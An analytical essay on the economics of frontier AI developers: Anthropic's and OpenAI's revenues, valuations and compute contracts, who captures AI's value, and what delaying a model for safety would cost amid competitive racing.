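OpenAI has no present profit to defend, and Anthropic has a little. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter works out to about $10 billion a year. A mature company might sell for 25 times its yearly profit, which would make Anthropic worth about $250 billion. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for a value of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares, and that OpenAI was raising money at a value of $1.25 trillion. At those valuations, more than four-fifths of Anthropic's value and all of OpenAI's would rest on profit that they have not yet shown they can earn.

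Anthropic has reportedly described a $30 trillion market to investors. That figure is what all customers together might spend in a year with all sellers, whereas the $30 trillion in Amodei's essay was the combined value of companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, or about 0.2% of that market. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the prices Amodei imagined, at which the market would be only $12 trillion a year even if AI did every job. To reach $30 trillion, sellers would have to charge half of what human workers cost, or find a great deal of work that nobody pays for today.

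The forecast can affect a developer's decisions even if the developer only partly believes it. Suppose Anthropic thinks it has a 5% chance of winning a tenth of a $30 trillion market and keeping 10% of its sales as profit. It would earn $300 billion a year if it succeeded, so its expected profit would be $15 billion a year, more than its adjusted operating profit today. These percentages are invented, and a sceptic like Zitron would choose much lower ones. At a 1% chance, the expected profit falls to $3 billion, and protecting today's customers matters more.

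Anthropic's spending commitments suggest that it expects to become far larger. Counting leases and contracts signed after September, it has committed to spending about $895 billion over the coming years, which is 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. It could not pay for that just by keeping its current customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company selling shares has reasons to exaggerate its ambitions, but the commitments are stronger evidence of what Anthropic expects because it cannot easily back out of them.

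Google and Meta want a share of the same enormous market, but unlike OpenAI, they also have very profitable businesses that a rival's assistant could damage. If Google let Gemini fall behind, it could lose search revenue it already earns. OpenAI would lose some subscribers if ChatGPT fell behind, but its investors are paying mostly for profits it has not yet made.

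## How much of AI's value do a few companies keep?

The latest quarterly revenues of Nvidia, the three big cloud businesses, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to more than $250 billion. That is far more than customers outside the industry spent on AI, because the total includes ordinary cloud services and counts many dollars more than once. OpenAI, for example, brought Microsoft about $10 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft in turn bought chips from Nvidia.

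### Following $100 along the chain

Suppose a business pays a developer $100 to use a model. Like Anthropic in the third quarter, the developer spends $58 on computing and keeps $15 before subtracting the value of the shares it gives its staff. The other numbers are assumptions. One cloud company receives all $58 and keeps about 35% of it, slightly less than AWS and Google Cloud keep on all their services. The cloud company spends $24 on chips, and the chip maker keeps two-thirds of that, roughly the share Nvidia keeps before tax.

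| | Receives | Pays the next company | Other costs | Keeps as profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 | $58 | $27 | $15 |
| Cloud company | $58 | $24 | $14 | $20 |
| Chip maker | $24 | none | $8 | $16 |

The three revenues add up to $182, although the customer paid only $100. Adding the profits avoids this double counting, because each company has already subtracted what it paid to the next one. Together the three companies keep $51. The other $49 goes to employees, electricity suppliers, builders and chip factories, and some of it becomes profit for companies such as TSMC.

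The cloud company's margin is the weakest assumption, since renting out expensive AI chips may be much less profitable than older cloud services. If the margin were 15% and spending on chips stayed the same, the cloud company would keep about $9 and the three companies together would keep about $40.

At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI spent $209 for every $100 it received from customers, even without counting shares given to staff. Investors supplied the other $109, so OpenAI's suppliers could earn a good profit while the company lost money.

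The $24 is depreciation on chips that the cloud company paid for earlier. Nvidia's data-center revenue in its latest quarter was about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the chips Nvidia sold serve search engines and other products, but much of its present profit comes from chips whose cost AI customers have yet to cover.

### How concentrated is each stage?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal sellers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

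AWS, Azure and Google Cloud have about 42%, 30% and 28% of their combined revenue. If nobody else sold cloud services, the index would be 42² + 30² + 28² = 3,448. Other companies do, so the index depends on how much they sell. If the big three had two-thirds of the market, they would contribute about 1,530 points. The remaining third would add very little if it were split among many small companies and about 1,110 if one company held it all, so the index would be between 1,530 and 2,640. This rough range is for cloud services in general, because the companies do not publish comparable figures for AI.

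The index can't be calculated precisely for chips, because Google and Amazon use many chips of their own design that they never sell. But any company with more than about 42% of a market pushes the index above 1,800 by itself, and Nvidia's share of AI chip sales is almost certainly larger than that. Manufacturing is probably even more concentrated, because TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and several of its competitors.

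The data on developers are too poor for the index to mean much. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed their revenue, but Google does not report what Gemini earns across its search, cloud and subscription businesses. Meta gives its assistant away. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, can take customers from OpenAI without producing any revenue for their developers. An index based on sales would therefore understate these companies' importance.

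Stock market weight is a cruder measure. S&P Global (2026) tracks 58 listed American companies with AI businesses, and the ten largest make up 78% of the total weight. Investors' money is concentrated, but the list leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and the large companies on it also sell many things besides AI.

### How much of the benefit goes to users?

A company's share of the price is different from its share of the benefit. If the $100 service saves the customer $500 worth of work, the customer gains $400, and the three companies keep $51, about a tenth of the $500 benefit.

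The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, and that customers got nearly all the rest. When a company learns to make something more cheaply, it can hold its price and take the saving as profit, or competition can push the price down until customers get the saving. Nordhaus compared changes in productivity with changes in prices and profits in the economy outside farming. He estimated that innovators kept around 7% of a new saving at first, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

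An invention that saves $100 a year would therefore earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 20 years the inventor would have kept about $35 of the $2,000 saved, or a little under 2%. Nordhaus's own figure comes from a similar calculation that gives later years less weight. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the value they created.

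The 2% figure is an average over half a century of inventions, many of which were easy to copy. Frontier models need data centers that few companies can afford, so their developers might keep more. But even if users receive nearly all the benefit of AI, 2% could be enough money to race for. In Amodei's scenario, AI does work that used to cost $15 trillion a year, and 2% of that is $300 billion, somewhat more than Nvidia now earns in a year at its latest quarterly rate.

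*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American users gain $172 billion a year from AI beyond what they pay, up from $116 billion in July 2025. In March 2026, the researchers asked each of 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives the annual total.

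The average is much higher than the amount a typical user would accept. Half of users said they would give up the tools for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be $16 billion a year rather than $172 billion. Most of the estimated benefit therefore goes to a minority who value AI highly. The true total could be higher than the estimate, because about 12% of users refused even $500. It could also be lower, because the question was hypothetical and people may answer differently when they actually have to give something up.

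By July 2026 the total had risen to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The number of users had grown, but the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare users' gains with a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, which is now out of date. OpenAI's consumer sales in the third quarter of 2026 work out to about $20 billion a year, and Anthropic's smaller customers spent roughly $9 billion over the year to September. If all $29 billion had come from Americans, US users would have received $183 billion of a combined $212 billion, or 86%. Including Google's and Microsoft's consumer sales would lower that share, while leaving out foreign customers would raise it. Collis put users' share at about 93% for 2024. These percentages are based on developers' revenue, and their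 profit from consumers, if any, is much smaller.

The survey also helps explain why developers keep so little. People who used several assistants did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, and the value they placed on it did not clearly depend on which assistant they used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. Someone might want $124 to give up every assistant but almost nothing to give up ChatGPT if they could keep Gemini, which limits what OpenAI can charge.

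When customers can switch easily, a developer can also have reason to hurry even if its users would benefit little from the speed. If a slightly better model persuades a customer to move $100 of spending from Google to OpenAI, OpenAI gains $100 of revenue, but the customer gains only the small difference in quality. OpenAI could lose a lot of money by delaying that model even if its users would hardly notice the delay.

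Much less is known about the gains to businesses, which provide most of the two developers' revenue. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity still appeared small, and that most companies used AI lightly or not at all. Developers may therefore keep a larger share of the benefit to businesses than of the benefit to consumers. None of these estimates subtracts the harm AI does to other people.

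### How much of the stock market depends on AI?

Axios gave no source or method for its figure of roughly 40%. Banks and researchers have published similar figures for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, by listing the companies they consider AI-related and adding up the value of their shares. JPMorgan counted 30 companies worth about 44% of the index in December 2025, according to Benzinga's *The S&P 500 Is More Concentrated Than The Nifty Fifty* (2025). Goldman Sachs put the figure at nearly 45% in the spring of 2026, up from about 25% in 2022, according to Suresh's *AI Trade Risk* (2026).

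The result depends on which companies are on the list. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) got 48.7% with a list of 41 companies, including eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. A utility may belong on the list because data centers need so much electricity, but it also supplies homes and would keep doing so if AI failed.

All these counts use each company's whole value, including Amazon's online shop and Google's existing search business. If AI accounted for half the value of the companies on Bianco's list, it would account for about 24% of the index. The 40% figure is therefore best read as the share of the market that belongs to companies with a large stake in AI, not the share that would vanish if AI disappointed investors.

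The autumn of 2026 offers partial evidence of how much the stock market depends on a few AI companies. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, a period in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly resigned. The S&P 500 fell 11.6% over the same weeks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*). When Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, the company's shares jumped 31% and the index rose 4.7%. One company can move the whole index, but much of the market did well while the AI companies struggled. In October, the S&P 500 fell about 1%, yet an investor with equal amounts in each of its companies would have gained about 5% (Sohn, 2026, *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker*).

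### Who would pay if AI shares fell?

Stocks make up a third of American household wealth, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). If AI-related companies make up 40% to 49% of the stocks households own, they account for 13% to 16% of household wealth. The richest tenth of households own about 87% of the stocks, so they would bear most of any loss.

But pensions spread the risk more widely. State and local pension funds hold $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9% to 11% of their assets, according to an Equable Institute analysis described in *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026). These funds pay teachers, police officers and other public employees. When their investments lose value, governments usually have to contribute more, by raising taxes or spending less on schools and other services, so a fall in Nvidia's share price can hurt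 even people who own no shares.

凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026) cites a Bloomberg review of more than 70 pension funds, which found that 44% of their stock investments were in technology. This is much higher than Equable's figure, but the two are compatible because Bloomberg counted all technology companies and looked only at stocks, while Equable counted AI-related companies and included the funds' bonds, property and other assets.

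凤凰网 also attributes a fall in share prices in early November to fears that newly elected Democrats would slow data center construction. If so, shareholders lost money because of the prospect of a slowdown, before any legislature had voted for one.

### How much of the economy depends on AI?

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that data centers have raised US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, by about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual boom with a scenario in which data center spending had followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra went on imports, which add nothing to American production.

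The rise in share prices that came with the boom added about as much, because people who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which Furman considers far short of a recession.

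The model may understate the danger because, as Furman warns in *What If?*, it tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. The financial system matters here because AI companies are borrowing heavily. 凤凰网 reported that technology companies had sold $296 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 by October 12, more than any other industry outside finance. If some borrowers could not repay, lenders might lend less to everyone else. The economy could also become more dependent on AI investment. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centers could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

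Other economists have reached similar or larger numbers by different methods. Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*, reported an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment and spending by shareholders who had grown richer together drove a third of the year's 2.2% US growth, or about 0.7 percentage points. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, calculated that households would spend about $200 billion less, or roughly 0.65% of GDP, if a fall in share prices made them $10 trillion poorer. That loss would hurt, but Americans would still produce more than 99% of what they would have produced otherwise.

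These estimates measure what the economy gets from building data centers and from high share prices. They exclude any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are still small.

### Do the companies that set the pace earn the most?

The companies that develop frontier models mostly don't keep the value AI creates. In their latest quarters, Nvidia, AWS and Google Cloud made a combined operating profit of about $106 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together lost about $14 billion after counting staff shares as an expense. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to train and release two of the leading families of models, while Nvidia affects the pace mainly through how many chips it can supply and who gets them. Google is the main exception, because it trains frontier models and already makes large profits from related businesses.

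The claim is therefore right that a few companies take most of the industry's present profit, but that profit goes mainly to suppliers. Consumers appear to get much more value from AI than developers receive from them. The financial risks also extend to taxpayers and pension savers who never chose to invest in AI.

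## What would a developer lose by slowing down?

OpenAI and Anthropic earn little or nothing today, so a delay mainly threatens sales and profits they expect later. A developer that waits may lose customers to a better model, lose some of its staff, and have to pay for computers it isn't using. Investors may offer less for its shares. It also loses the research its next model would have helped with. These losses overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. For example, a fall in the share price mostly reflects sales that investors expect the company to lose.

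### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its registration statement that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than competitors' and may affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). For example, it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that the first public version of the filing, on October 26, disclosed this delay.

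In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But it also warns that accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation will be more likely if its models improve faster than its safety measures (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

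These warnings show that Anthropic thinks a delay could hurt its business, but they are weak evidence of how much. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk, so companies list remote risks alongside likely ones.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous. According to Purnell's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, the company said in February 2026 that it would no longer delay if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason may be commercial, since customers are more likely to leave when a rival's model is nearly as good. Anthropic may also think that delaying does little for safety if somebody else builds the same thing a month later.

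Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It evidently thought it could bear the losses from a short delay.

### Do customers switch?

Spending on AI models can shift between developers very quickly. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and Anthropic had $4.6 billion (Parekh 2026, *AI*). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, which raised Anthropic's share of their combined revenue from 26% to 63%. The two companies count some sales differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, but that can't explain such a large change.

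Much of this was new spending, because OpenAI's sales were growing too. A developer that is late can therefore miss a lot of sales even if none of its existing customers leave, because customers who are buying AI for the first time, or buying much more of it, tend to choose whichever model is best at the time.

The third quarter is some evidence of what happens when a developer's models disappoint. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a difficult period: customers disliked several of its Claude Opus models, its Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, but in the third it grew only about as fast as OpenAI's. Anthropic still earned 63% of the two companies' combined revenue.

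So the difficult period did not drive customers away in large numbers. It may have slowed Anthropic's growth a lot, but other things were slowing it too. Anthropic's prices were falling, some people think business customers use less AI in the summer, and doubling sales gets harder as a company grows.

Quarterly totals can also hide a shift that starts late in the quarter. OpenAI's run rate suggests its sales were rising fast by the end of September. Just after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic was worried enough about OpenAI's momentum to consider releasing a new model to counter it, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

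OpenAI released another model in November, but the run rate it quoted that month was from September, so the unchanged figure can't show whether the release attracted customers.

Anthropic's contracts do little to keep customers from leaving. In June 2026, the company had a backlog of about $10.8 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), or roughly two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It is offering lower prices to persuade businesses to sign contracts that last several years and have a fixed minimum payment. The more businesses sign, the less a late model will cost Anthropic.

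Anthropic also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). This compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year ago. A high rate doesn't prove loyalty, because increased spending by some customers can outweigh the loss of others. If ten customers spent $1 million each last year, and four then left while the other six raised their spending to $15 million each, the rate would be 900%.

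### Computing capacity that Anthropic must pay for

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $540 billion to $900 billion, largely because reporters counted different things at different times. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of signed deals to $125–150 billion of extra capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Parekh reached about $800 billion by adding up each partner's amount, including about $161 billion of five-year leases on systems that use Google's chips. The amended filing of November 2 put the total at $895.4 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Another amendment eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

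The $895.4 billion total leaves out $125–150 billion of extra Google capacity for 2028 to 2031. Including that capacity would bring it above $1 trillion.

The table gives Sean's account of the three big cloud contracts and Forlini's figure for SpaceX, which rents out computers full of Nvidia chips. The information on SpaceX's exit clause comes from inter.capital and applies to a contract SpaceX disclosed in May. Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX up to October, whose terms may differ.

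| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem; otherwise pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | mid-2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
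| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, at least in the May contract |

An exit clause limits how much Anthropic would lose by leaving its contract with SpaceX. The contract costs $1.25 billion a month and could cost up to $45 billion in total, but Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice, paying about $3.75 billion over that period. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost another $3–5 billion. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through its own AI models, can also use the clause.

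About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's total commitments falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, or about $8.2 billion every six weeks. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it delays a model, so the $8.2 billion is not itself a cost of waiting. But most of Anthropic's costs are fixed, so it can't cut these payments if its sales fall short.

The computers don't have to sit idle during a delay, though. Serving customers took only $2.4 billion of computing in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, and research and development took several times as much. If Anthropic postponed a training run, it could use some of the freed computers to serve customers and buy less of the expensive short-term capacity it needed in the third quarter.

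Amodei has said that Anthropic has to reserve computing power years before it knows how much it will sell. To be safe, it plans for growth so slow that he sees only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. That should leave room for a delay of a few weeks. But in the filing that Kahn quotes, Anthropic also says it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Mills reported that if Anthropic missed certain payments, it might also default on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to computers. The cost of slower growth could therefore rise suddenly once Anthropic ran short of cash.

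### Staff, investors and lost research

Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. Researchers who want to build the most capable models might well leave a developer that stopped building them, and staff who own shares might leave if they thought the share price would fall. But some people leave for the opposite reason. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, had joined because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he said the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. The *Pacing the Frontier* petition also suggests many people at frontier developers would welcome a slower pace. A short delay may therefore keep as many staff as it drives away.

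Investors could make a delay expensive because developers still depend on their money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% when its third-quarter sales figure came out, and he thinks the drop was small only because people already knew about the company's recent difficulties. At a value of $1.4 trillion, a 4% drop is $56 billion. That drop was a response to disappointing sales, and investors might react less harshly to a deliberate delay.

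A lower share price adds to the cost of a delay only if the company needs to sell shares. To raise $70 billion at a value of $1.4 trillion, Anthropic would have to sell 5% of the company. If its value fell by a tenth, it would have to sell about 5.6%. If the price later recovered, the old shareholders would have given away an extra 0.6% of the company, or about $8 billion. But if the lower price was right, they would have lost only the future profits that the delay cost them.

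Suppliers also lend money. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Lenders that also sell chips and computing have their own reasons to want Anthropic to keep growing.

Lost research may matter more than any of this if AI is doing much of the work of building its successor, because a developer without its next model has to do its research with a weaker one. By June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and a typical engineer produced about eight times as much a day as in 2024, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic says in its filing that its models "increasingly perform our research", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

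The faster AI progresses, the more a developer loses from the same delay. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a developer six weeks behind its rival has a model that scores 8% lower. If AI speeds up research until the measure doubles every three months, the same six-week lag leaves its model 27% lower. Customers choose between the models on sale at the time, so they would see a much larger difference between the two.

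The figures for code probably overstate this effect. Writing code is only part of research, and engineers who produce eight times as much code don't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries. Computing capacity also limits how many experiments a developer can run, however good its models are.

### What would six weeks cost?

Suppose a developer's sales are $16.8 billion a quarter and growing by 45% a quarter, as in Anthropic's first figures for the third quarter. If a six-week delay makes all its future sales arrive six weeks later, its sales at every date will be about 16% lower than they would have been, because six weeks is 6/13 of a quarter and 1.45^(−6/13) = 0.84.

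The delay would reduce the developer's revenue over the next year from about $155 billion to about $130 billion. The difference is a little over $24 billion, or about $2.7 billion in profit at a profit margin of 11%.

In effect, the developer repeats the six weeks just before the delay, when it sold $7.1 billion, and never reaches the last six weeks of the year, when it would have sold $31.5 billion. The loss is large because sales are growing so fast. If sales were flat, the two periods would bring in the same amount and the delay would cost nothing.

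Other assumptions give much smaller losses:

| Assumption | Sales lost in a year | Profit lost at an 11% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sales grow 45% a quarter, and all of them arrive six weeks late | $24.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| The same, but with growth of 20% a quarter | $8.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| The same, but with growth of 10% a quarter | $3.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Existing models sell as before, growing 20% a quarter, and a new model due in six months raises growth to 45% | $5.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

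The last row is probably the most realistic for a delayed training run, because customers can't abandon a model over a successor they haven't seen. Anthropic's revised third-quarter figures, which include a higher profit margin, would raise the first row to about $26 billion of sales and $3.9 billion of profit.

The profit column is based on costs falling in line with sales, which may not happen if a developer has promised to pay for computing. Suppose a developer normally spends 58% of its revenue on computing and 31% on everything else, and has committed to buying $70.7 billion of computing for the year. With growth of 45%, it needs about $76 billion of computing even after the delay. Because that exceeds its commitment, it can still cut its computing bill, and $2.7 billion is a fair estimate of the profit it would lose.

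If the developer's sales grow 20%, it would need only about $57 billion of computing even without a delay, so it is already paying for more than it needs. Each dollar of lost sales then saves it only 31 cents, all in costs other than computing. Losing $8.0 billion of sales therefore reduces its profit by $5.5 billion instead of $0.9 billion. A developer that grows more slowly than expected loses fewer sales by waiting, but it may lose more profit, and its profit is smaller to begin with.

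All these estimates assume that the delay postpones sales but loses no customers. If it also drove away 5% of the business permanently, the developer in the first row would lose roughly another $6.5 billion of sales in the first year, and more in later years. There was little sign of such losses in the third quarter, but Anthropic was still releasing models then.

Even the largest of these losses would not endanger Anthropic. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

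### Delaying a release, delaying a training run and halting

A developer that delays releasing a finished model has already paid to train it and starts losing sales at once. But it can use the model in its own research, so it doesn't have to fall behind in building the next one. It can also end the delay at any time. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed some product launches as well as a training run, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

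A delayed training run costs almost nothing at first. Anthropic's current models stayed on sale (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). The loss comes months later, when the new model would have gone on sale, and by then six weeks of sales may be worth much more. At 45% growth a quarter, sales double in less than six months. But the developer can use those months to catch up. Anthropic delayed pretraining but not all its research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), and better methods found in the meantime could shorten the training or improve the result. The developer also has to give up some other work. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend.

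Halting for good would cost far more. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030. If its sales stayed at the third-quarter level until then, it would take in about $288 billion. Adding the $146.7 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September brings the total to about $435 billion, which is less than the commitments alone. The tens of billions of dollars it raised by selling shares in November would fill that gap, but it would also have to cover four years of staff and other costs.

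Steady sales are an optimistic assumption for a developer that halts alone, because its rivals would keep improving and most of its customers could leave whenever they liked. If sales fell by 10% a quarter, Anthropic would take in only about $130 billion by the end of 2030. It would have to sell its unused computing capacity or persuade its suppliers to take it back. The suppliers might agree while other customers were waiting for computers, but Google and Amazon are entitled to the full minimum payment under their contracts.

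## When would a company race even at a risk to itself?

A developer in Anthropic's position would give up about $2.7 billion of profit by delaying a model for six weeks, provided the delay only postponed sales and drove nobody away. Whether that is too much depends on the danger the delay removes. Suppose the next model has some chance of ruining the company, perhaps through an accident so bad that lawsuits or governments would finish it off, and six weeks of safety work would lower that chance. Call the fall in the chance of ruin D, the company's worth to its owners V, and the cost of the delay C. The owners gain by waiting if

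D × V > C.

If V is $1.4 trillion, the value Anthropic was aiming for, and C is $2.7 billion, a delay would roughly pay for itself if D were only about 0.2 percentage points, such as a cut in the chance of ruin from 1% to 0.8%. Even if C were $5.5 billion, the loss for a slower-growing developer tied to its computing contracts, D would need to be only 0.4 points.

Ruin would also harm people outside the company. If H is that harm, society gains from the delay when D × (V + H) > C. The difference between this rule and the owners' depends on the disaster. If it destroyed the company and did $500 billion of damage to everyone else, the D needed to justify the delay would fall only from 0.19 to 0.14 points, so owners and society would nearly always agree on whether to delay.

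A company's owners and society would disagree about when a delay is worthwhile to reduce the risk of a disaster that killed everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $2.7 billion delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of their deaths by at least one in 1.3 million. For the owners to benefit, it must lower the chance by about one in 500. Users also lose something when a better model comes late. Six weeks of everything American consumers get from AI is worth about $21 billion, and adding all of it to the cost of the delay would still leave society's threshold at about one in 140,000.

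Some harms would not ruin the developer. If a model helps criminals defraud pensioners and the developer survives the scandal, D is zero no matter how much the pensioners lose.

### How rivals change D and C

Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin all of them, and safety work during a delay would halve each developer's risk. The total risk would fall from about 3% to 1.5% if they all waited, but only to about 2.5% if one waited alone. Waiting alone might reduce the risk even less, because a rival could use the six weeks to build the same dangerous model first. Rivals don't reduce D in this way when the accident would ruin only the company responsible. A developer therefore has a stronger financial reason to prevent its own scandals than to prevent a shared catastrophe.

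Competition also raises C if customers who switch to rivals never come back. Losing 5% of the business for good would cost the owners of a $1.4 trillion company $70 billion. Adding this to the $2.7 billion of postponed profit raises the necessary D from 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines both effects in one model. Three developers divide their computing among research, safety and customers during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out all three. If they survive, each is worth something, and one also wins a commercial prize. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

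Gan takes the baseline from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that baseline, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. To see what one developer would choose, suppose a surviving developer is worth $100 billion and the prize is worth another $300 billion, the ratio Gan uses. Gan's payoff formula then gives these results.

| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of the developer deciding |
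|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | $48 billion |
| It slows down, the other two don't agree to | 57% | $38 billion |
| All three slow down | 6% | $159 billion |
| The other two slow down, it races | 39% | $224 billion |

A developer that slows down alone lowers everyone's risk by 18 points, and its rivals slow down a little too. But it finishes about four years after them, its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1%, and its owners are $10 billion worse off. If all three developers slowed down, each would be worth more than three times as much as in the race, but each could gain another $65 billion by secretly returning to full speed. Racing pays better whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

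At the racing pace, each month of delay costs a developer about 2.75% of its expected value, with 2.5 percentage points of that coming from worse odds of winning. If the expected value is $1.4 trillion, the loss is $38.5 billion a month, many times the profit Anthropic would lose by making all its sales six weeks late.

That figure comes from an assumption, though. Gan supposes that racing developers put half their computing into research, then chooses how much arriving early matters so that they would do this at a 75% risk. Developers might instead be racing because they think the risk is much lower. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, competition for the prize explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed pace.

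### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Gan's developers expect to profit from the race, though they would profit more from a slower one. Companies may also race when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, work out when this happens. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

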